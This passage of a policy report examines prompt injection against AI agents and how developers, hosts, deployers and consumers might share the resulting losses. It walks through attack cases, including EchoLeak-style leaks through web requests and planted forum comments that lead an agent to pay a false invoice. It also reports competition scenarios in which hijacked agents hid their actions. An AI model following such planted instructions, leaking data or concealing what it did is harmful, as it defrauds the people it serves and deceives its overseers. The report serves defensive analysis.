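The first version can't deal with new customers, and the second is of little use to someone managing a mailbox, so most businesses would choose the third.

The third version is safe only if the deployer finds every way the agent can communicate. In EchoLeak, the data left in a web request, so the assistant did not need to send an email. In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it has composed itself. Without that restriction, an agent could put a passport number into a web address and reveal it by opening the page.

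The second property is also easy to read too narrowly. A payment card has to count as access to a sensitive system. Otherwise, an agent that reads web pages and holds a card, but no private files, might seem to have only two properties and fall outside the rule, even though it could still pay the licence-key scammer.

The limit applies to each session, and a new session starts with an empty context. But some agents save notes for later sessions. If an agent summarises a hostile page and another session loads the summary together with private files, the summary may bring the planted text into that session. A deployer would have to treat such notes as untrusted too.

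Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. The agent could start by browsing the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. Anything planted in the pages it read would remain in its context and could distort its work on those files, but could not make it send them out.

The rule targets the worst results of prompt injection. Meta warns that the rule does not cover misinformation in the agent's answers or the agent's own mistakes, so it would not protect the resident who gets a wrong bin-collection price. Meta also acknowledges that the rule is a poor fit for some useful agents, such as those that work in the background with nobody available to approve anything.

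### How well people approve

Human approval is the usual exception to the Rule of Two, so security depends heavily on whether people read what they approve. Meta mentions the danger of a user "blindly confirming" a warning but gives no figures.

People heed some browser warnings and ignore others. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt used records from Firefox and Chrome to study more than 25 million warnings shown to real users. People clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, they clicked through a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. The large difference between two browsers' warnings about the same problem suggests that design affects whether people heed them, although the browsers' users may also have differed.

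Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. That figure doesn't measure carelessness, because most of the requests were probably harmless. A better measure would be how many harmful requests people approve during ordinary work.

Attention fades because almost all the requests are harmless. Suppose the accounts clerk's agent asks for approval 40 times a day, or 10,000 times in a working year. At 2.6 successful injections a year, the clerk would have to spot about three bad requests among 10,000. If the agent asked only before paying a new payee or writing to a new address, perhaps twice a day, the clerk would be looking for the same three among 500. Each request would also be easier to judge, because the clerk would know whether the company had a new supplier.

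The person approving an action also needs reliable information. In most scenarios of the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, the hijacked agent had to hide what it had done, so an agent's own description of a payment may be part of the attack. The approval screen should take the recipient, amount and attachments directly from the pending action. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

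The NCSC distinguishes approving each action beforehand from watching an agent and intervening when necessary. Watching takes less time, but it suits reversible actions. If an agent sends a booking file outside the company, the person watching can't get it back.

### A deployer's own test

The council page about bin collections was part of a test that Saxton ran in September 2026 on a home system of several agents. Besides the false price, the planted instructions told the assistant to write a file, run a command, create a task, email configuration files to an outside address and start another agent.

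Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like the system's scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time, four of the six instructions reached the model, which gave the correct price and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

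The model declined on its own, so the system's permission checks never had to block anything. Saxton welcomed the result but does not rely on it, because the next page will use different words. Saxton relies instead on a small program that runs before every tool call. Once an agent has read a web page, the program blocks any call that writes, sends or executes anything for the rest of that run. Saxton tested the program separately by replaying recorded tool calls, and repeats the test after every change to the settings.

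Three runs are too few to show much about the model. Each run contained four instructions, and none of the twelve succeeded. Even if the twelve had been independent, the true success rate could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. If each run counts as one trial, that limit rises to 63%. Saxton also wrote the attacks without revising them after they failed. None looked like a natural part of a question about bins, in the way that the licence payment looked like a natural step for an agent fixing an error. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and may only partly reflect real conditions.

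The replay test is stronger evidence about the permission checks, because a program that checks only what an agent has read and the action it requests makes the same decision however persuasive the page is. The program could still fail if someone had put an action in the wrong category. Saxton's program lets reading continue, and if that includes opening any web address, an agent could still leak data as EchoLeak did.

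A test like this also covers the deployer's own combination of software and permissions, which a developer's benchmark can't. Saxton learned from the test which kinds of hidden text reached the model. Few small businesses could write such a program, but many could publish a harmless test page and check what their agent does with it.

### Consumers

Consumers can be deployers too, but they have much less control than a company. The developer designs the settings, and a consumer has no security staff and can't negotiate the contract. Consumer agents are also widespread. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of users of Perplexity's general-purpose agents in the millions.

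In December 2025, OpenAI advised users of its Atlas browser to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't need them, read confirmation requests carefully, and give specific instructions instead of telling the agent to do whatever their emails require. These precautions are sensible, but the first two reduce the convenience people bought the agent for.

In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms for customers outside Europe also required users to evaluate the accuracy of the output, with human review where appropriate. They limited the company's liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A customer paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240. If a page like one that Unit 42 found caused the agent to transfer $5,000, the customer would lose at least $4,760, even with a valid claim.

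Courts may not enforce such terms in full. In the EU and the UK, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer. A judge might consider it unfair to make people check every action of a product sold to act for them. American consumers have less general protection against unfair terms.

They may also have trouble getting the money back from their bank. US rules limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, but generally exclude transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the means of access. Nobody has settled how that exclusion applies to an agent, which isn't a person. FKKS expects disputes with sellers to depend on what authority the consumer gave the agent and what confirmations the product required. Someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act can also become bound by it, so a consumer whose agent buys running shoes because of a planted instruction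 should return them.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has expressed doubts about making end users responsible for governance. In its January 2026 report on agents, quoted by secureagentics, the ICO called this "unlikely to be workable in all cases". The ICO describes such reports as early thinking, not formal guidance.

It would be fair to hold consumers responsible for risks they clearly chose to accept, such as by turning off payment confirmations after a plain warning. Leaving the standard settings alone and asking for help with a calendar doesn't amount to accepting a risk.

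### Answering for an agent

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was, in effect, a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

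British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. As FKKS explains, the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, and it involved a chatbot that nobody had tampered with. If a planted review made a shop's chatbot quote a false returns policy, the shop could argue that it had taken care and that a stranger had lied. That defence would be weak for some of the shops Kaya and colleagues studied, because their chatbots mixed customers' reviews with the shop's own text.

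A deployer may share legal responsibility with the company that made the tool. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against the maker of a screening tool, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense.

### After a data leak

When an agent leaks personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version place primary responsibility on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. This is normally the deployer, such as a company that connects an agent to its customer records. The provider usually only processes the data on the deployer's behalf.

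The controller must protect the data with appropriate security. It must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them. secureagentics gives the example of a support agent that follows a planted instruction and emails a customer's medical history to a stranger. The deployer has to report that breach even if the fault lay in the model.

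A deployer can report only what it knows about, and an attack like ShadowLeak might leave no trace in its records. In such cases the deployer depends on the provider's logs. A provider that processes data for a controller must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay.

The GDPR also gives victims a right to compensation for financial loss and distress, which the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate. A successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the controller can't escape liability merely because a criminal caused the leak. The travel agency would therefore have to justify letting one agent both read public forums and send customers' files to any email address.

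### The AI Act's duties on deployers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and monitor how the system works. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules applies to these duties too.

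An employer whose agent ranks job applicants would have to do all of this. Article 26 also requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and representative, but only as far as they control the data. Applicants write their own CVs, so this requirement adds little protection against text hidden in them.

A deployer can take on the provider's heavier duties by changing what a system is for. If an employer took a general office assistant that nobody had classed as high-risk and used it to choose whom to hire, the employer could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The employer would then be responsible for making the system resistant to attack.

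Consumers have none of these duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The GDPR has a similar exception for purely personal or household activity.

### Official guidance

Most official advice on securing agents is voluntary and provisional. The NCSC issued its August advice after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions, and formal guidance will replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards.

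Voluntary advice can still affect liability. FKKS expects the standard of reasonable care to rise as good practice becomes established, so courts may later find it negligent to run a largely unsupervised agent in ways that seem acceptable now. If a deployer gave an agent unrestricted access after five governments had advised against it, the deployer would have trouble arguing that a resulting loss was unforeseeable.

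In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has less to offer deployers so far. In November it published a draft report on attacks against agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The report is mainly meant to give the field a common vocabulary. A separate project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI, which US agencies have had to call "super intelligence" since a September executive order. The project outline NIST released in January covers predictive systems, not agents.

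In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed American advice, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, stopping the agent, recovering and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. But the document defines an incident as significant action that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. That definition would exclude an agent emailing a booking file because an attacker had planted instructions in a forum comment, so the deployer would have to rely on its ordinary plans for a cyber-attack.

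## Dividing responsibility among developer, host and deployer

Developers, hosts and deployers can each take precautions that the others can't, so it is natural to say that they share responsibility. Shared responsibility can mean that each party has its own duties, with no rule about who pays for a loss, but then the victim has to work out whom to sue. It can mean that each party pays a fixed percentage of every loss, careless or not, which avoids most arguments about fault. Or it can mean that one party pays the victim immediately and then tries to recover the money from the others, which leaves the arguments about fault to companies that can better afford them.

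### The Frontier Model Forum's list of duties

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* calls agent security a shared responsibility, but only in the sense that different parties have separate duties. The brief names developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and supporting software, third parties such as merchants and host sites, and users. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

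The most concrete tasks are for deployers, who can isolate the agent from other systems, restrict its access, watch for unusual behaviour, check its inputs and outputs, and keep logs where appropriate. Developers should assess how customers are likely to use their models and keep working on defences against prompt injection. The entry for host sites says only that they may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. It lists no task concerning text that strangers post on their pages, and the entry for tool suppliers lists no tasks at all.

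The Forum's brief is most specific about deployers. Their controls are mostly ordinary software, which is easier to describe precisely than a model's resistance to persuasion. But the Forum's members are developers, who sell to these deployers.

The brief also doesn't set a level of resistance at which a developer has done enough. Setting one would be hard now, since the Frontier Model Forum itself notes that many agent security problems lack standard benchmarks. The brief leaves open whether human approval is a real safeguard or, where users click through requests, an "illusion of oversight". It also doesn't specify who compensates a victim.

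### Card fraud and chip terminals

American card networks used liability to get both banks and shops to adopt chip technology. A chip card generates a new code for each purchase, which makes it very hard to copy, but the chip doesn't help in a shop whose terminal reads only the magnetic stripe. The networks therefore announced that from October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal would bear the loss from in-person fraud on a chip card. Until then, the bank that issued the card had borne it. The bank would still bear the loss if both it and the shop had adopted chips, or if neither had.

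Purchases made with a chip card at a chip terminal rose from under 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit card spending in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa (2019) reported that between September 2015 and March 2019, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87% at shops with chip terminals and by 62% at all American shops. The Kansas City Fed, which looked at debit cards over a longer period, found that counterfeit fraud on the networks run by Visa, Mastercard and Discover fell from 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 cents in 2017, but was back at 9.1 cents in 2021. On the smaller networks, which traditionally require a PIN, it rose from 3.2 to 4.4 cents and then fell to 1.7.

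One possible reason for the rebound is that criminals copied the magnetic stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal would fall back on the stripe. Fraud with lost or stolen cards also nearly tripled on the large networks, where chip cards often worked without a PIN. The liability rule had rewarded shops for installing chip terminals, which did not stop a thief from using somebody else's genuine card.

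Criminals can also move to places where the device is irrelevant. Hayashi (2025) notes in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* that online card fraud jumped in many countries after they introduced chips, but rose only gradually in the United States. The shop generally bears the loss from online fraud, but the card issuer bears it if the shop used 3D Secure, an extra identity check. Despite this incentive, American shops have adopted 3D Secure less widely than shops in Australia, the UK and the EU.

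A similar rule could work for agents when a precaution is as easy to verify as a chip terminal. It is easy to establish whether a payment tool came with a check on new payees, whether a company switched the check off, and whether a forum removed a reported comment, but much harder to establish whether a model was resistant enough. Card networks also have contracts that bind banks and, through them, shops. No such contract connects a forum's owner to the developer of an agent that visits the forum, although a marketplace could write one for agents that shop there.

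### Equal shares of scam losses

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund eligible customers who are tricked into sending money to criminals. The customer's own firm normally pays within five business days, and the firm that held the criminal's account bears half the cost. Refunds are compulsory only up to £85,000 per claim. Firms may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse customers who were not cautious enough, unless the customer was vulnerable.

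Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, covers the scheme's first year. The monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms repaid 65% of all losses from these scams, up from 54%. The scheme applied to every firm at once, so Frontier Economics had no comparison group and could not separate the scheme's effect from other causes. But the largest falls were at the firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand, which supports the view that the scheme contributed.

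An equal split can weaken incentives, as the earlier numerical example showed. But in Britain it gave the firms receiving stolen money a new reason to look for criminals among their customers, because they had generally paid nothing before and now bore half the loss.

The scheme's overall benefit is uncertain. Prevention and administration cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. Scams that sent money abroad, which the scheme does not cover, grew by £39 million a year. If the scheme caused all of that growth, its net effect would range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain, even after counting likely savings from scams not yet reported. Frontier Economics considers a gain more likely, because scams would probably have increased without the scheme.

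UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, points to a 19% rise in these scams in 2025. Its figure counts scams when the firm closes the claim, which can be long after the payment, and includes scams outside the scheme. It also objects that only banks reimburse victims. According to the evaluation, 69% of cases by number start on online platforms, which contribute nothing to the refunds. These platforms are the closest equivalent to content hosts, so the British scheme in effect exempts the hosts.

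Fixed shares of the loss would suit a developer and a deployer, which already have a contract and could agree on the percentages, but would suit hosts badly. If every host had to pay a third of the loss, a volunteer would owe that much even if their forum had carried a malicious comment for only an hour.

It is also unclear whether the British scheme covers payments by agents. Frontier Economics quotes a definition under which the criminal must deceive or persuade a *consumer* into transferring money. Businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover count as consumers, so the two-person travel agency could qualify. But if a web page misled the agency's AI agent, nobody deceived either person, and their payment firm could refuse to reimburse them on that ground.

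### Paying first and recovering later

When a payment is unauthorised, EU law already separates the refund from the question of who finally bears the loss. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) concerned a customer of a Polish bank who typed her login details into a fake copy of its website and lost about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. The court held that the bank had to refund her first, by the end of the next business day, and could then try to recover the money by proving gross negligence. A bank may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports its grounds to the authorities.

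Under a similar duty for agents, the customer whose passport details leaked would not have to work out whether the developer, the agency or the forum was at fault. The agency would pay because it dealt with the customer, and would then seek to recover the money from the others. That helps only if the agency has the money to pay and a legal right to recover it.

New EU payment rules would create such a right against some hosts. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, banks would have to refund customers tricked by somebody posing as the bank. An online platform would be liable to the bank if somebody had reported the fraudulent content and the platform had failed to remove it. The platform's liability would depend on notice, as a road authority's often does. The Council, which represents member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October, according to Berryman's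 *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A parliamentary committee approved the rules on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

Singapore assigns losses from certain phishing scams in a fixed order. IMDA's *Understanding the Proposed Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*, from the country's communications regulator, describes the sequence:

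1. The bank pays if it broke any of its listed duties, such as notifying customers of outgoing payments.
2. If the bank met all its duties, the phone company pays if it broke one of its own, such as filtering scam texts.
3. If both met their duties, the customer gets nothing under the framework.

The framework took effect on 16 December 2024, with an added duty for banks to watch for fraud, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement Shared Responsibility Framework for phishing scams*. Its short lists of duties make the framework easier to apply than a general negligence test. But a phone company that failed to filter its texts pays nothing if the bank also broke a duty, and a customer can bear the whole loss if both companies met their duties.

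### The cloud model

Companies that rent out computing power, such as Amazon Web Services, have long divided security duties with their customers under the name "shared responsibility". The provider secures the buildings, the machines and the software that divides the machines among customers, while the customer secures its own data, passwords and settings. The division varies by product. A customer who rents a bare virtual machine has to update its operating system, but one who buys a finished email service does not. Duties for agents could be divided in the same way, so that a company that builds its own agent on another company's model would take on more of them than one that buys a finished product.

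The 2019 theft of data from the American bank Capital One shows a weakness of this approach. The bank stored the data, which covered about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, in Amazon's cloud. The attacker got in through a firewall that the bank had misconfigured, and used it to request access keys from an internal Amazon service. The bank paid an $80 million penalty and $190 million to settle customers' claims. But Amazon could make the same mistake less dangerous for all its customers, and later in 2019 it introduced a version of the service that was harder to exploit in this way.

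The way cloud providers and their customers divide security duties would suit an agent's permissions, payment limits and logs, which ordinary software controls. But it doesn't determine who should bear the loss when the settings were reasonable and the model followed a stranger's instructions anyway.

### A false invoice

A hypothetical case shows how the choice of rule affects who pays for a loss and what precautions are taken. A manufacturer with 200 employees uses an agent to order and pay for parts. Before ordering, the agent checks a supplier forum for reports of delivery problems. A stranger's comment there claims that one of the manufacturer's suppliers has changed banks, and links to an overdue invoice for €40,000. The agent pays the invoice, but the supplier never sent it, and nobody can trace the thief.

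The developer had shipped the agent with a check that required a person to approve every new bank account. The manufacturer switched the check off because it delayed orders. Another reader had reported the comment three days before the payment, but the forum's owner had not looked at the report.

If the developer always pays for the loss, it will fund better training and detectors, and it may make the check on new accounts impossible to switch off. Those changes also benefit careful customers. But the manufacturer has little reason to restore the check voluntarily, since the developer would pay for the next false invoice too. The developer might also raise its prices for everyone or stop offering payments.

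If the forum always had to pay, it could hold every comment until a moderator had read it. But a forum that earns €15,000 a year can't pay €40,000 and can't afford many moderators, so it would more likely block agents or close its comments. The agent would still be just as easy to mislead on other sites.

If the deployer always pays, the manufacturer bears the loss and will probably switch the check back on. Suppose it pays ten new accounts a month, and each check takes ten minutes of an employee's time at €40 an hour. The checks would cost €800 a year, which is worthwhile if they prevent one such theft in 50 years. But the developer and the forum would have little reason to improve anything.

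Under the fourth rule, any party that failed to take the precaution expected of it pays. The manufacturer had switched off the check, and the forum had ignored a report for three days. If they split the cost equally, each pays €20,000. The developer pays nothing, provided it can show that it tested the model and used the usual defences.

| Who is responsible | Who bears the €40,000 | What that party would fund | What the rule neglects |
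|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Training, detectors, a permanent check on new accounts | The manufacturer's settings |
| Host | Forum, as far as it can pay | Moderation, or blocking agents | The agent's weakness on other sites |
| Deployer | Manufacturer | Human approval of new accounts | The model and the reported comment |
| Whoever omitted a precaution | Manufacturer €20,000, forum €20,000 | Approval of new accounts; prompt handling of reports | Losses that occur when everyone was careful |

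The fourth rule gives the best incentives here because it requires each party to do only what it could do at a reasonable cost. But the equal split weakens the forum's incentive, since the forum would owe the full €40,000 if it alone had been careless and owes only half because the manufacturer also made a mistake. An order like Singapore's, with the deployer first, would leave the whole loss with the manufacturer and give the forum no reason to read its reports.

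Current law doesn't reliably produce this result, because an American forum would probably be immune and a European one would owe money only if the manufacturer had another legal claim.

The manufacturer's bank might also have stopped the payment. Under the European Parliament's agreed rules, payment firms must check that the recipient's name matches the account number and refuse the payment if it does not. This check would catch an invoice that listed the supplier's name with the thief's account number, but not one that named the thief's account holder as the supplier's new billing company. The rules also provide a refund for people tricked by a fake bank employee, but it would not apply here because the thief posed as a supplier.

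### The same text in other places

Now suppose the thief had posted the claim about the new bank account on their own website. The thief would owe the full €40,000 but cannot be found, and there is no honest forum owner to share the loss. The manufacturer would bear all of it because it had still switched off the check. That is twice its share in the forum case for the same mistake. Its share would fall again if the company renting web space to the thief had ignored a report, since that company would also have failed to take a precaution.

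The thief might instead use a former employee's account to change the supplier's bank details in the manufacturer's own files. The manufacturer is then both host and deployer, and it bears the full €40,000 because it should have closed the account. Requiring an employee to approve payments to new bank accounts might not have helped, because the employee would probably compare the invoice with the supplier file, and the two would match. The manufacturer should be expected to limit who can edit bank details and to confirm changes by phoning the supplier on a number kept somewhere else.

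If the files had been on an online storage service and the thief had exploited a flaw in that service, the storage provider might owe the money instead. The fourth rule therefore needs a separate list of expected precautions for each place where tampered text can appear.

If everyone did what was required of them, the fourth rule leaves the loss with the victim. A manufacturer can usually absorb a €40,000 loss, but a consumer may not be able to, so for consumers the rule would need a compensation fund or a requirement that the deployer or developer pay first.

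### Proving what happened

A rule that always makes the deployer pay requires little evidence about anyone else. A rule that assigns fixed shares requires proof that tampered text caused the payment. The fourth rule also requires proof of what each party did. In the false-invoice case, that proof consists of the product's original settings and records of when the manufacturer changed them and when the forum received the comment and the report about it.

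The agent's log should show what text entered its context before the payment. A web address alone is not enough, because the forum may have deleted the comment, and a cloaked page may look different to an investigator. The software that fetches pages should save each response exactly as the server sent it, with the time, before reducing it to plain text. It could also send a hash, a short code calculated from the file, to an outside service. If anybody later changed the saved copy, its hash would no longer match the one held by the service.

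Parties may have reason to lose their records. The manufacturer's log, for example, would show that the manufacturer had switched off the check. A court could assume that any logs a party doesn't produce would have hurt its case. The EU's Product Liability Directive already lets courts presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

An outsider harmed by a hijacked agent may not even know whose agent it was. The victim can see what the agent did, while the company hosting its model knows the account but not what the agent did elsewhere. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two:

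1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a marker, such as an invented reference code, in something the agent will read, and notes when the agent reads it.
3. It sends the marker and a narrow time window to the companies that host models.
4. Each company searches its logs for the marker and identifies the matching account.

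Exact codes work well if the agent's operator isn't trying to hide. In the tests, searches recovered every code planted in conversations and in the servers' responses to a hacking agent. On web pages, the software that extracts text for the model sometimes removed a code, but the best-placed codes survived more than 60% of the time even when a language model extracted the text.

An operator who wants to hide can rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which destroys exact codes. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use combinations of ordinary features, such as a page's purpose, layout and style. The authorised body secretly chooses five features from a long list, and the model's host looks for sessions containing at least three or four of them, depending on the setting:

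| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found when the operator knew the list | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false matches matter because a search may cover many innocent customers. If 10,000 web sessions were active in the time window, a 10.6% false match rate would wrongly select about 1,060 of them. Choosing seven features and requiring six of them to match cut the rate to 0.23%, or about 23 sessions, but found only 76.7% of the marked pages. A result like this justifies investigating an account but isn't enough to bill the customer €40,000.

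The manufacturer already knows which agent paid the invoice, so it doesn't need this search. But the thief's comment, like any long, distinctive passage, can serve as an exact marker. Once the forum confirmed that the comment was malicious, model hosts could search their logs for it and warn every customer whose agent had read it.

The method fails if the operator runs the model on its own machines or if the host keeps no logs, as some business contracts require. It also identifies the agent's owner, not the person who planted the text.

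### Contracts

The developer and the manufacturer can divide losses between themselves by contract, whatever the general law provides. Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the manufacturer pays €500 a month for its agent, the cap is €6,000. The manufacturer would then bear €34,000 of the loss, even if the developer was entirely at fault.

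An indemnity might not fill the gap, because indemnities in these contracts usually cover claims by outsiders and the manufacturer lost its own money. An indemnity would be more useful if the agent had paid the thief with a client's money and the client had sued.

A buyer can also negotiate for precautions. The contract could require the developer to keep the check on new accounts on by default, store logs for a year, and report newly discovered attacks within a few days. It could set a higher cap for losses caused by the developer breaking one of these promises. Large buyers have the bargaining power to get such terms, but a two-person travel agency will probably have to accept the standard contract.

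None of this binds the forum. The manufacturer may have accepted the forum's terms of use when it registered, but such terms normally limit the forum's liability.

### Insurance

A crime policy is the type of insurance most likely to cover a false invoice, but American courts have disagreed about similar frauds on people. In 2016, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by the oil company Apache, whose staff had changed a supplier's bank details after a phone call and a fraudulent email, because it considered the email incidental to the fraud. In 2018, another federal appeals court held that the software company Medidata's computer fraud cover applied after forged emails led its employees to wire $4.8 million to a thief. A planted comment that makes an agent pay without human involvement looks more like computer fraud than either case, but an insurer could argue that the owner had authorised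 the agent to make the payment.

Many insurers sell separate cover for payments that customers are tricked into making, often with a lower limit. Some require the customer to confirm new bank details by phone. A manufacturer that let its agent skip that step might not be covered for the loss.

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from other policies. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, covering almost any use of AI, for policies that insure against claims over company directors' conduct and professional errors. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would rarely pay for a false invoice anyway. The exclusion for professional errors would matter more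 to a deployer such as the travel agency if a customer sued it over something its agent did.

Some insurers see AI losses as a business opportunity. In 2025, Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced cover for companies sued over AI tools that perform worse than expected. To price such a policy, an insurer needs to know how the tool performed in tests and what it has permission to do. The insurer could charge the manufacturer less for keeping the check on new accounts, rewarding the precaution before anything went wrong.
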